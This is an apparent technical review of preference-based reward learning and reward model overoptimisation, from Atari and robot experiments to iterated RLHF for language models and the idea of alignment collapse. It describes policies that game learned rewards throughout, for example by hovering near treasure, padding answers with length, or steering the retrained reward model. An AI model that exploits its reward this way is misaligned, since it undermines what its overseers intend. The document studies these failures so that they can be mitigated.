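In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The labellers in the 2018 experiment prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points. According to Ibarz and colleagues, this sometimes made dropping the ball worthwhile, because the restart offered an easy hit. The same happened in Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge, the game score doesn't penalise dying, but labellers marked down clips in which the character died, and the policy became passive.

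The labellers were shaping the reward in all these games. The difference probably depends on whether the policy can earn the shaping reward without doing the task. A car that keeps gaining on the car in front eventually passes it, but a Breakout player can repeatedly lose the ball and earn the reward for an easy hit, just as the simulated bicycle earned its bonus by circling.

Built-in rewards have loopholes too. *PEBBLE* describes a simulated two-legged robot that got the maximum score from its expert-designed reward while walking on only one leg. After 200 human comparisons, a policy trained on the learned reward used both legs. Comparisons also work when nobody has written a reward. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips with 900 comparisons, which took people less than an hour.

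### What happened when the reward model stopped changing

Christiano and colleagues repeated their experiments with all the comparisons collected at the beginning of training. They used about the same number of labels, but these covered only the behavior of an untrained agent, and the results were poor. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. This is probably because an untrained agent constantly misses the ball and hardly ever scores, so the early clips contain plenty of evidence that losing a point is bad but little evidence that winning one is good.

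This test doesn't show whether a reward model is safe to freeze once it has also been trained on good play. Ibarz and colleagues therefore took the final reward model from their most successful run of each game, froze it and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The new policies did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, even though they had a fully trained reward from the first step. This suggests that a changing reward was not a serious obstacle to learning. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policies did much worse. The predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed, which is severe overoptimisation.

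Over stretches of 1,000 steps, the predicted reward in these games generally tracked the true reward well. Over 25 steps the match was looser, and Ibarz and colleagues think that policies exploited the imprecise timing. For instance, if a reward model gives reward just before the player picks up a treasure, a policy can gain more by hovering next to the treasure than by taking it. A frozen model would keep rewarding the hovering, whereas under joint training it would soon appear in the clips, the labeller would mark it down, and the next version of the model would stop rewarding it.

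This is good evidence that fresh labels matter in these games, but live training isn't always smooth. Ibarz and colleagues also saw the game score drop temporarily under joint training while the predicted reward rose, especially when some labels were wrong. These episodes ended once new comparisons corrected the model. Human labellers made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons, which did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.

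Other faults persisted. In games that require a lot of exploration, labellers tended to prefer clips in which the policy seemed to be heading somewhere promising. The policies then got stuck in what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where they repeated the same fruitless behaviour. Retraining on more labels of this kind can't solve the problem, because the reward model has correctly learned what the labellers reward, and their labels don't reflect the goal.

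Freezing a reward model can cause a collapse in some runs and not others. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) froze a reward model at the point where the policy stopped acting at random and began to learn. In one run with the Ant robot, the predicted return rose far above anything the robot could achieve, and the robot's true performance collapsed. This didn't happen in the other runs, so the average loss was small and not statistically significant. A designer who trained only once or twice might have missed the failure.

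### Keeping training stable while the reward changes

Joint training worked in these experiments partly because the researchers took several precautions. These were needed partly because refitting the reward model can change the scale of its predicted rewards without changing their ranking. Consistent answers from people tend to widen the gaps between predicted rewards, while contradictory answers shrink them.

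Suppose a policy can choose between two actions, A and B, each of which ends the attempt. The reward model gives 10 points for A and 8 for B, and the training algorithm has stored these as its estimates. After a refit, the model gives 5 for A and 4 for B, so A is still better. But the algorithm corrects an estimate only when it processes that action again. When it next processes A, it lowers that estimate to 5, while the estimate for B is still 8. The policy then switches to B, the worse action, even though the reward model still ranks A higher.

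In this example, one try of B puts things right. In longer tasks the error lasts, because the algorithm builds each estimate out of the next one:

new estimate = reward now + γ × stored estimate for the next situation

With γ = 0.9, a steady reward of 1 per step has a value of 10. If the reward drops to 0.5, the correct value is 5. But the first update gives 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5, and the second gives 0.5 + 0.9 × 9.5 = 9.05. Each update removes only a tenth of the remaining error. With γ = 0.99, the value used in the 2018 experiment, each update removes a hundredth, and it takes 230 updates to remove 90% of the error.

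#### Normalisation

The simplest precaution is to *normalise* the reward by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. If all rewards halve, so does their standard deviation, and the policy receives the same numbers as before. Christiano and colleagues set the normalised reward's standard deviation to 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. Ibarz and colleagues also used 0.05, recalculated the adjustment every 100,000 steps, and report that the choice of standard deviation was important for stability.

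Subtracting the average moves the zero point, which can matter a great deal when attempts differ in length, as it did for the robot that preferred to lunge and fall. It was harmless here because both teams had turned each task into one continuous episode, so a constant shift affects every policy equally. Normalisation cannot help if refitting changes which behaviour ranks higher, because the stored estimates are then wrong at any scale.

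#### Recomputing stored rewards

Algorithms that reuse past steps store them in a *replay buffer* along with their rewards, which become outdated when the reward model changes. *PEBBLE* rescores the entire buffer after each change. In a test on a four-legged walking robot, this step alone improved performance considerably. Ibarz and colleagues avoided outdated rewards by not storing any. Instead, the current reward model scored each batch of old steps when the algorithm drew it from the buffer.

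The technique is still in use. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) trains a traffic controller on preferences from a language model and rescores all stored steps after every update. Rescoring corrects the stored rewards, but the value estimates already learned from the old rewards take longer to correct.

#### Tapering the labels

Early in training, the reward model needs many comparisons, because a policy that trains on a useless reward may pick up habits it never loses. Later it needs a steady supply of new ones, because the policy keeps reaching situations that no earlier clip showed. Christiano and colleagues balanced the two by starting with a batch of comparisons of random play and then slowing down. For the robots, the initial batch was a quarter of all labels. After T steps of training, the labelling rate was proportional to

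2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

so it had fallen to half after 2 million steps and to a quarter after 6 million. In the Atari games, the reward model also trained on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that old clips of poor play didn't drown out the new ones. Human labellers keep to such a schedule only roughly. Progress on one robot was irregular because a contractor had worked at unusual times.

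#### The choice of learning algorithm

Christiano and colleagues used *policy gradient* methods, which learn from the policy's latest behaviour and then discard it, so old rewards can't distort training for long. For the robots, they also adjusted a bonus for varied actions, because a policy that has settled into one way of moving may not try another that now earns more reward.

An algorithm that throws experience away has to collect more of it, however. Ibarz and colleagues used DQN, which estimates the value of each action and reuses up to a million stored steps. Without expert recordings, and with 6,800 labels compared with 5,500 in 2017, DQN scored 1,600 on Enduro and 100 on Breakout, where the policy gradient method had scored 0 and 20. It scored lower than the policy gradient method on Beamrider (3,000 against 10,000) and Q*bert (5,800 against 13,000). Neither algorithm was better overall,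 so a changing reward does not rule out reusing experience.

*PEBBLE* makes a stronger case for reuse. On three walking and running tasks, with 1,400 simulated comparisons, its algorithm did as well as the same algorithm trained on the true reward. A policy gradient version fell short of its true-reward counterpart even with 2,100 comparisons. Rescoring explains only part of the difference, because the method also starts by rewarding the robot for reaching unfamiliar situations, which gives labellers more varied clips to compare than random movement does.

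### Can a learned reward train a new policy?

A policy can do well under joint training even if the final reward model is poor. Each version of the model only has to improve the policy as it is at that point in training, so the last version may be accurate only for the kind of behavior the policy showed near the end. This matters to anyone who wants to reuse the model with a better algorithm or a different robot.

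In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a first policy jointly with a reward model, froze the model, and used it to train new policies from random starting points. Their main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with 2,000 simulated comparisons in each run. They varied only how long the first policy trained, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. Longer training improved the first policy but made the new policies worse.

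The difference may come from which clips were compared. With 1 million steps, the clips ranged from poor running to good, but with 8 million the first policy soon ran well, so most comparisons were between two good clips. The reward model therefore had few examples of the stages between flailing and running well, where a new policy needs guidance. This explanation is a hypothesis. In a small grid world, extra practice did not hurt the new policies in the same way.

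McKinney and colleagues traced the failures more directly in another grid world. The policy earns reward for staying in one of two rooms, so the comparisons contain few examples from the other. A single network sometimes predicted very high rewards in parts of that other room because no data contradicted them. The first policy never found these spots, but some of the new ones did and earned a true return close to zero. When the team averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the first policy trained with the same reward. Five networks rarely make the same random error in the same place. If one predicts 20 points for an empty corner and the other four predict 0, the average is 4, too low to draw a policy away from a true reward of 10.

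Averaging can't remove an error that all the networks share. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained a network to predict the reward in a grid world where the agent must reach and cover a goal block. The network predicted reward well enough to encourage the right behaviour there, but it relied on a cue that only accompanied success. If the world also contained an object that destroys goals, the learned reward would have led the agent to that object, and the true return would have been zero. Other networks trained on the same data could easily learn to rely on the same cue.

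The 2017 and 2018 results therefore suggest that joint training is a good way to get a policy but a less reliable way to get a reusable reward function, unless the training data also include the mistakes that a new policy will make.

### Recent work on control tasks

Some newer methods combine the two sources of reward. Instead of learning a reward from nothing, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from an expert's formula and learn only a correction:

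repaired reward = expert's reward + learned correction

In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and compares the policy's behaviour with that of a reference policy, which may be mediocre but is reasonably safe. If the reward formula ranks a pair of behaviours wrongly, the correction could either raise the reward for the better one or lower the reward for the worse one. The method favours lowering, on the assumption that most loopholes come from rewards that are too high.

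This can reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose there are 100 actions, and the formula ranks a bad action first and the best action second. A single comparison between the top-ranked action and the reference exposes the error, and the next policy picks the best action. With randomly chosen pairs, only one in 50 includes the top-ranked action, so finding the error takes 50 comparisons on average. The method can also stop too early. If the second-ranked action is better than the reference but not the best, the policy keeps winning its comparisons, so they don't prompt any further change to the correction.

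Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks, including pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses and motorway traffic, with simulated preferences and three runs of each. After two repairs, it clearly beat all alternatives on three tasks, and on traffic it matched a reward learned from scratch. Several alternatives fluctuated or got worse as they collected more preferences, because small changes in the reward caused large changes in the policy. The repaired rewards could also train new policies. With longer training, performance did not deteriorate on two tasks, but it eventually did on the insulin task.

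The method of updating a reward model also matters. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) first trained a robot's reward model on demonstrations, then continued training the same network on preferences. After the switch, the adjustments to the network shrank almost to zero, and the reward stopped improving. Keeping the first model and learning a separate correction worked far better. A reward model can also change too much and forget the original task when it trains on new comparisons. *FLoRA* (2025), a method for adapting robots to personal preferences, addresses this by limiting the update to a small set of added parameters, which preserved the original reward in a drawer-closing task.

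*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) removes the reward model altogether and treats the policy's own probabilities as its preferences. If the policy chooses one action 60% of the time and another 20% of the time, its probability of preferring the first is 60/(60 + 20), or 75%. Training raises this figure when a labeller chose the first action. On six control tasks, the method matched or beat a standard algorithm and trained more steadily. But on those tasks it generated its preferences from value estimates based on the built-in reward, so the result doesn't show that human comparisons could replace that reward.

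Another reason to avoid a single reward is that it can't represent circular preferences. Suppose a labeller prefers whichever robot is better on two out of three features: position, speed and stability. Robot A ranks first, second and third on these, B ranks third, first and second, and C ranks second, third and first. A beats C, C beats B, and B beats A, so no set of scores can reproduce these preferences. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, instead look for a policy that no other policy beats on average. They prove that such a policy exists under standard conditions and needs no memory of earlier steps. In tests on 13 simulated robot tasks, their algorithm learned more efficiently than an earlier preference-based method, but only two of the tasks involved circular preferences. In the other 11,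 the preferences came from the built-in reward.

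## Language models: one reward model or several rounds

A chatbot's answers have no built-in score like that of an Atari game. In their 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues took the gold reward from a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by choosing the one it scored higher in each pair. The researchers fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of these choices, then used each smaller model to train a language model. Since the gold model can score any response, they could track the gold reward throughout training.

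### The curve of overoptimisation

The gold reward first rose and later fell. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the results:

R = d(a − b ln d), where d = √(KL distance)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The constant a sets how much the policy gains early on, and b sets how quickly the proxy loses its value as the policy moves away. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the formula gives:

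| KL distance (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 14.1 | −0.84 |

The curve peaks where its slope, a − b − b ln d, equals zero. That gives ln d = a/b − 1 = 1.5, or a KL distance of about 20. The gain falls back to zero when ln d = a/b = 2.5, at a KL distance of about 148. This is about 7.4 times the KL distance of the peak, a ratio that is the same for any values of a and b.

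Gao and colleagues think b mostly reflects errors on responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers tend to be better among the starting policy's responses, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the policy then writes answers far longer than anyone wants. Larger reward models had a smaller b but nearly the same a. In the numerical example, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises its height from 1.8 to 3.1.

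A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL distance, so the larger policy did not exploit the reward model sooner.

The same curve appears without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, making the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the starting policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also describes how often GPT-4 prefers the responses of policies trained with DPO and similar methods, with half the typical error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for response length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

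### What more comparisons can achieve

The simplest way to improve a fixed reward model is to collect more comparisons. Gao and colleagues' reward models did hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but going through the same ones four times did not. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data.

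Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. They assume that the gold rewards of possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL distance of at most K, the average gain cannot exceed

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

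Both limits hold because the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. Picking the best of n responses moves the policy by roughly ln n nats, so a budget of K nats allows a gain of about √(2K). Similarly, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The policy has no information about the others, so it can't do better than the best of those 2pM.

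If pM is 1,000, the data limit the gain to 3.9 standard deviations, and moving the policy further than 7.6 nats cannot raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it to 4.5. Doubling the limit from 3.9 to 7.8 would take about 8 trillion relevant comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward grew with the square root of the logarithm of M, as predicted, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The trend also held when a third of the labels were wrong. They selected or reweighted sampled responses instead of training a policy, so the result may not carry over exactly to reinforcement learning. The theory assumes that someone chooses the pairs in advance, without knowing which responses are good. Retraining in rounds breaks this assumption, because each new batch of pairs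 comes from a policy that has already improved.

### Retraining in practice and in theory

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, 2025) trace retraining in rounds for language models to Anthropic's 2022 work. Anthropic's reward models were unreliable for high-scoring responses because the data contained few of them. In each round, its researchers collected new comparisons, retrained the reward model and restarted the policy from its initial version. Meta also retrained its reward models on new batches of human comparisons while developing Llama 2 in 2023. Ackermann and colleagues note that for Llama 3, Meta used several rounds of selecting good responses, imitating them and applying DPO.

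Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict what rounds should achieve. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the total gain is

k × (d/k) × (a − b ln(d/k)) = d(a − b ln d) + b × d × ln k

The last term is the benefit of retraining. In the example above, splitting the distance to the peak across four rounds adds 0.4 × 4.48 × ln 4, or about 2.5, which raises the gain from 1.8 to 4.3.

This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that every new reward model is as good for the current policy as the original was for the starting policy, and that each round continues from where the last one stopped. Under these assumptions, every round brings the same gain. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula, and they warned that it must fail if the rounds become too short.

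### Four rounds compared

Wolf and colleagues ran the experiment with a small policy model (410 million parameters) and even smaller reward models (70 million). In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters chose the better one. They trained a new reward model on these choices, then used it to train the policy for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every version of the experiment with eight random seeds and one with four.

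The KL penalty was too weak to do much against overoptimisation. With β at 0.0001, a divergence of 200 nats reduced the reward by only 0.02 points. In the first round, the policy did overoptimise, and its average gold score collapsed below zero beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the initial version kept a positive score even at such distances.

#### Which comparisons to train on

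The reward model can learn from only the newest comparisons, from all comparisons so far, or from a fixed-size sample drawn equally from every round. Using all comparisons worked best. It led from the second round onwards, and in the fourth round its lead was clearest between 50 and 200 nats.

The pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons by then, while the others had 1,000. When the datasets were the same size, mixing old and new comparisons did only slightly better than using new ones alone. The advantage of pooling therefore probably came more from the amount of data than from including older comparisons. A single round's 1,000 comparisons also fall below the threshold of about 2,000 that Gao and colleagues observed, though that threshold may differ for other models. Pooling requires no extra labels, but the reward model takes longer to train.

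#### Which reward models to use

A designer can also keep the old reward models and combine them instead of pooling data. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the models' scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging the networks' parameters to make a single model. Suppose four reward models give a response 5, 4, 4 and −1. The average is 3, which still encourages the response, but the minimum is −1, so a single low score is enough to discourage it.

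With the small reward models, none of these methods clearly beat using the newest model alone. Taking the average or the minimum of the scores worked much better with reward models of 160 million parameters, and came close to pooling by the fourth round. Both methods require running every reward model throughout policy training, so they need more compute with each round.

#### Where to restart the policy

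Restarting from the initial policy was the most robust choice. It discards the previous round's training, but also any bad behaviour learned from it. Continuing from the latest policy was the worst choice. The policy overoptimised in the first two rounds, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth, even with retrained reward models. By then its responses had also become less varied, so reinforcement learning had fewer alternatives to try.

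A compromise is to start each round from the average of the parameters of the previous round's starting and trained policies. Performance with this method improved steadily from round to round, but it did not perform as well as a full restart and could not recover the runs that had overoptimised most severely. It worked better with the larger reward model.

These results don't match the prediction of equal gains in every round. Improvements flattened after three rounds for most methods, and some overoptimisation remained after four, whichever options Wolf and colleagues chose. But their test of continuing from the latest policy was harsh, because each round ran for a fixed number of steps and could go far past the peak. Gao and colleagues' calculation covers rounds that stop earlier. Wolf and colleagues also recommend stopping early if the policy does not restart.

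The gold model also gave every new round perfectly consistent labels. Human labels contain errors, and retraining can reinforce them.

### Reweighting old comparisons

New labels are expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues reweight the old ones. They update the reward model because a simple network may be inaccurate on later policies' responses, even if it was trained on unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's responses.

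Suppose answers improve up to 200 words and then get worse, but the reward model can only fit a straight line between length and quality. The starting policy usually writes 50 to 150 words and occasionally 300. The best line for these answers slopes upwards, however many comparisons there are, because most of the answers are short. Once the policy writes 300 words, the best line for its answers slopes downwards.

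The remedy is to give each old comparison a weight that shows how typical its two responses are of the current policy:

weight = [P_now(A) / P_start(A)] × [P_now(B) / P_start(B)]

P_now and P_start are the probabilities that the current and starting policies give to a response. If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to write A and half as likely to write B, the weight is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. In the example, the few comparisons between long answers would count heavily and make the line slope downwards. Reweighting could not add long answers if the data contained none.

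With language models, the weights vary enormously because small changes in the probability of each word multiply over a whole response. A few comparisons with very large weights could then dominate the fit. Ackermann and colleagues therefore flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014.

The table shows how often the gold model preferred each policy's response to the reference response. Each figure comes from a single run.

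| Task and policy | Ordinary reinforcement learning | DPO | Reweighting, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 64.8% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 70.3% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 12.4% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 67.6% | 69.5% |

The method beat ordinary reinforcement learning every time, but the weights were flattened so strongly that they probably don't explain most of the gain. Much of the gain came from measuring the KL penalty from a more recent policy. Only the small two-dimensional task used the full weights, so its results support the theory more directly.

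The policy in these experiments carried over from each stage to the next and kept improving. It probably avoided the failure seen in Wolf and colleagues' runs because a much stronger KL penalty (β = 0.05) kept the policy at each stage close to the one for which the reward model had just been refitted.

### A larger reward model that stays fixed

A company can also spend its money on a bigger reward model and leave it unchanged. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on comparison data, then used each one to train the same 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

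The largest reward model, with 72 billion parameters, gave the best results on ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts on which a language model compares answers. Its lead was clearest after a correction for style, which removes the advantage of features such as length. The policy trained on the smallest reward model lost much of its score under this correction. It had raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers, while the policy trained on the largest model kept its answers much more stable in length. The largest model also raised scores by about 3% on a mathematics competition but made almost no difference to programming.

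Smaller reward models gave noisier rewards, and training on them needed extra measures to stay stable. Wang and colleagues list a KL penalty and rescaled rewards among these measures, and they needed neither with the largest reward model.

But the fixed model worked with restricted prompts and a short training run. Prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made the policy's training unstable and sometimes made it collapse. Wang and colleagues therefore took the reinforcement learning prompts from the reward model's data set. They also removed mathematics prompts, because including them had lowered the policy's score on the mathematics competition by 2%. Their final models trained on the learned reward for only about 800 steps.

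They also added a written rule to the learned reward. If the policy answered an English prompt partly in another language, it received 10 less than the lowest reward in the batch. This corrected a known fault without new comparisons or retraining.

Wang and colleagues did not test retraining, so their results don't show whether a larger fixed model is a better use of resources than several rounds with a smaller one. The two approaches also work together. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the larger reward models did better in the repeated rounds as well. A large model makes fewer mistakes on unfamiliar responses, and new comparisons let it train on those responses.

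### Why test accuracy can mislead

Researchers usually judge a fixed reward model's strength by how often it picks the better response in a fixed set of comparisons. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on such comparisons resist overoptimisation equally well.

Wang and colleagues were more cautious about relying on test scores. Their reward models scored from 92.0 to 95.2 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Low-scoring models usually trained poor policies, but the highest-scoring model did not always train the best one. A three-point difference in score also gave little indication of how strongly the smallest reward model would reward longer responses.

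Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a more striking mismatch in creative writing. Their reward models, or judges, are language models that read two stories and name the better one. The judges learned from a gold model, a 32-billion-parameter language model trained on the votes that stories had received on Reddit. *Answer-only* judges learned to give the verdict immediately by imitating the gold model's choices. *Thinking* judges wrote out their reasoning first and learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for agreeing with the gold model.

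On a fixed set of human-written stories, the thinking judges agreed with the gold model more often than the answer-only judges did at every size. Raychev and colleagues then used the judges to train policies with an online form of DPO, in which the policy kept writing new pairs of stories and a fixed judge chose between them. In seven of eight settings, the policy trained by the answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold model. Policies trained by thinking judges also fell further from their peak by the end of the run, losing an average of 130 Elo points, compared with 60 for those trained by answer-only judges.

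More training on the judging task could make a judge less useful. A thinking judge saved partway through its training was 79.2% accurate and the final version was 82.3% accurate, but the earlier version trained a better policy.

Accuracy measures how often a judge is wrong, but a policy can exploit only consistent mistakes. Suppose one judge gets 20% of pairs wrong at random, while another gets only 10% wrong, always because it favors stories that open with a dream. The first judge's mistakes slow the policy's learning without pushing it toward any particular kind of story. The second judge is more accurate, but it will teach the policy to open every story with a dream. The test may also include few stories with dreams, in which case it would hardly reveal the fault.

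This is one possible explanation, but Raychev and colleagues did not establish the cause. The judges differed in how they were trained as well as in whether they wrote out their reasoning. The gold model was an answer-only judge, so its preferences may have matched those of the answer-only proxies. When a different language model compared stories from two of the settings, it preferred the answer-only story in 42 of 80 cases, a margin too small to show a clear preference.

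Using a larger judge helped more reliably. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, increasing the answer-only judge from 4 to 14 billion parameters raised the policy's peak rating from 1,488 to 1,719, so using a judge much larger than the policy can help. But a high gold rating did not guarantee good writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the answer-only judge's highest-rated policy began with the same line.

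## When retraining entrenches errors

Retraining a reward model on the policy's latest outputs usually improves it, as Wolf and colleagues found over four rounds. But the policy generates the responses that people label next, so each change to the policy also changes the next reward model. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that standard training does not account for this effect and can therefore go wrong even when every label is correct. In the failure they call *alignment collapse*, the policy exploits a weakness in the reward model, and retraining on the resulting responses leaves the weakness in place or makes it worse.

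### Correct about every answer, wrong about the next

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the true value of an answer depends only on its length and equals 6y − y², where y is the length in hundreds of words. The best answer has 300 words and is worth 9 points. The reward model is too simple to fit this curve and can learn only one number, the reward per hundred words. Each time the policy changes, retraining sets this number so that the latest answer's reward equals its true value.

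| Length of the policy's answer | True value | Rate per hundred words after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 5 | 5 |
| 300 words | 9 | 3 |
| 400 words | 8 | 2 |
| 500 words | 5 | 1 |
| 600 words | 0 | 0 |

As long as the rate is positive, a longer answer earns more, so the policy keeps lengthening its answers past the best length. It stops only at 600 words, where the answer is worthless. After every retraining, the reward model scores the policy's current answer correctly but still mispredicts the effect of making it longer, because labels on answers of a single length don't show how value changes with length.

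### Leader and follower

Gauthier and colleagues treat the loop as a *Stackelberg game*, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy is the leader, and the reward model is the follower because retraining fits it to whatever the policy produces.

Let θ stand for the policy's parameters and φ for the reward model's. J(θ, φ) is the policy's average reward minus the KL penalty, and φ*(θ) is the reward model that best fits the labels on the policy's outputs. A leader that takes the follower's response into account maximises

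F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ))

Since θ appears twice, a small change in the policy has two effects:

slope of F = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) × (dφ*/dθ)

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, the only term standard training uses. It treats the current reward model as fixed and makes responses that score well under it more likely. The second, the *parameter-steering term*, measures how a change in the policy's outputs would alter the retrained reward model, and how much reward the policy would gain or lose as a result.

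In the length example, the ordinary gradient at 400 words is +2, the current rate for another hundred words. But adding those words would also lower the retrained rate by 1, which takes 4 points off a 400-word answer. The steering term is therefore −4, and the total is −2. This total is the true slope of the value at 400 words, so a policy that followed it would shorten its answers to 300 words.

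The two terms add up to the correct result here because retraining always gives the current answer its true value, so maximising the reward after retraining also maximises the true value. This guarantee doesn't hold when the labels are comparisons instead of numbers. Comparisons leave the zero point of the reward arbitrary, so a policy that anticipated retraining might gain by steering the reward model towards higher scores for everything. Gauthier and colleagues prove that standard training omits the steering term and settles on a poor policy in one simple case, but they don't prove that including the term always improves alignment. Their analysis also assumes honest labels, so it doesn't address the further problem of a system that can influence the labels themselves.

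### From one update to a correction

Computing the steering term exactly requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter of the reward model, which is impractical for large networks. Gauthier and colleagues propose *foresighted policy optimisation*, which estimates the term from the effect of a single training step.

Suppose the reward model predicts 0.9 for a response whose true value is 0.4. The squared norm of the prediction's gradient, which measures how strongly the prediction reacts to changes in the model's parameters, is 2. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is 0.1. One step on this response changes the prediction by about

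−0.1 × (0.9 − 0.4) × 2 = −0.1

so the new prediction is about 0.8. A drop means that the model had overrated the response, and a rise means that it had underrated it. The method adds a term proportional to this change to the response's reward:

corrected score = predicted reward − k × (predicted reward − true value) × squared gradient norm

where k sets the strength of the correction. With k at 0.3 and a squared norm of 2, three responses might compare as follows.

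| Response | Predicted reward | True value | Correction | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.30 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.12 | 0.72 |

Standard training would favour A, the worst response. The corrected score favours C, the best.

This version needs the true value, which is normally unknown. A second version, called *lookahead*, estimates the error by comparing the reward model before and after its latest update. If the update lowered a prediction from 0.9 to 0.8, dividing the drop by the learning rate (0.1) and the squared norm (2) gives the original error, 0.1/(0.1 × 2) = 0.5. This calculation is valid only if the update trained on that same response. In practice the update trained on earlier responses, so the method relies on the new responses having similar errors.

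Both versions also simplify the steering term. The exact term counts how training on a response would change the rewards of all the policy's responses, but the approximation counts only the change in that response's own reward. It therefore penalizes overrated responses and gives underrated ones a bonus. This simplification may be an advantage, because it removes most of the incentive to make the reward model give higher rewards overall.

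### The two experiments

In the first experiment, the policy chooses a point in a ten-dimensional space. The true value function is bell-shaped, with a single peak of 10. The reward model is a small network with two hidden layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy takes 15 training steps, then the reward model trains on the latest 50 labelled points, five of them new. Under standard training, the policy first approached the best point, then drifted away. With the correction, using true values, it converged to the best point. The result held across five random seeds.

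The second experiment used Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. For each of 500 prompts, the policy wrote eight short candidate responses. Standard training picked the one with the highest predicted reward, and the two corrected versions picked the one with the highest corrected score. The policy then learned to imitate the chosen response, and the reward model trained on a comparison between that response and one from a frozen copy of the original Llama model.

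Afterwards, each trained policy answered the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the answers, which were not labeled by policy.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins among decided comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction with true preferences against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead correction against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
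| Correction with true preferences against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The corrections did not noticeably affect general knowledge. All three policies scored about 49% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

The version with true preferences has an unfair advantage. If n is the squared gradient norm, its formula is the same as

corrected score = (1 − kn) × predicted reward + kn × true value

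In the example with three responses, the true value makes up 60% of the score. Gauthier and colleagues also tested a linear reward model in 50 dimensions, where k was 0.1 and n was 12 at the best point. There the true value had a weight of 1.2 and the reward model had a weight of −0.2. A policy trained largely on the true value should find the best point whether or not the theory of steering is correct.

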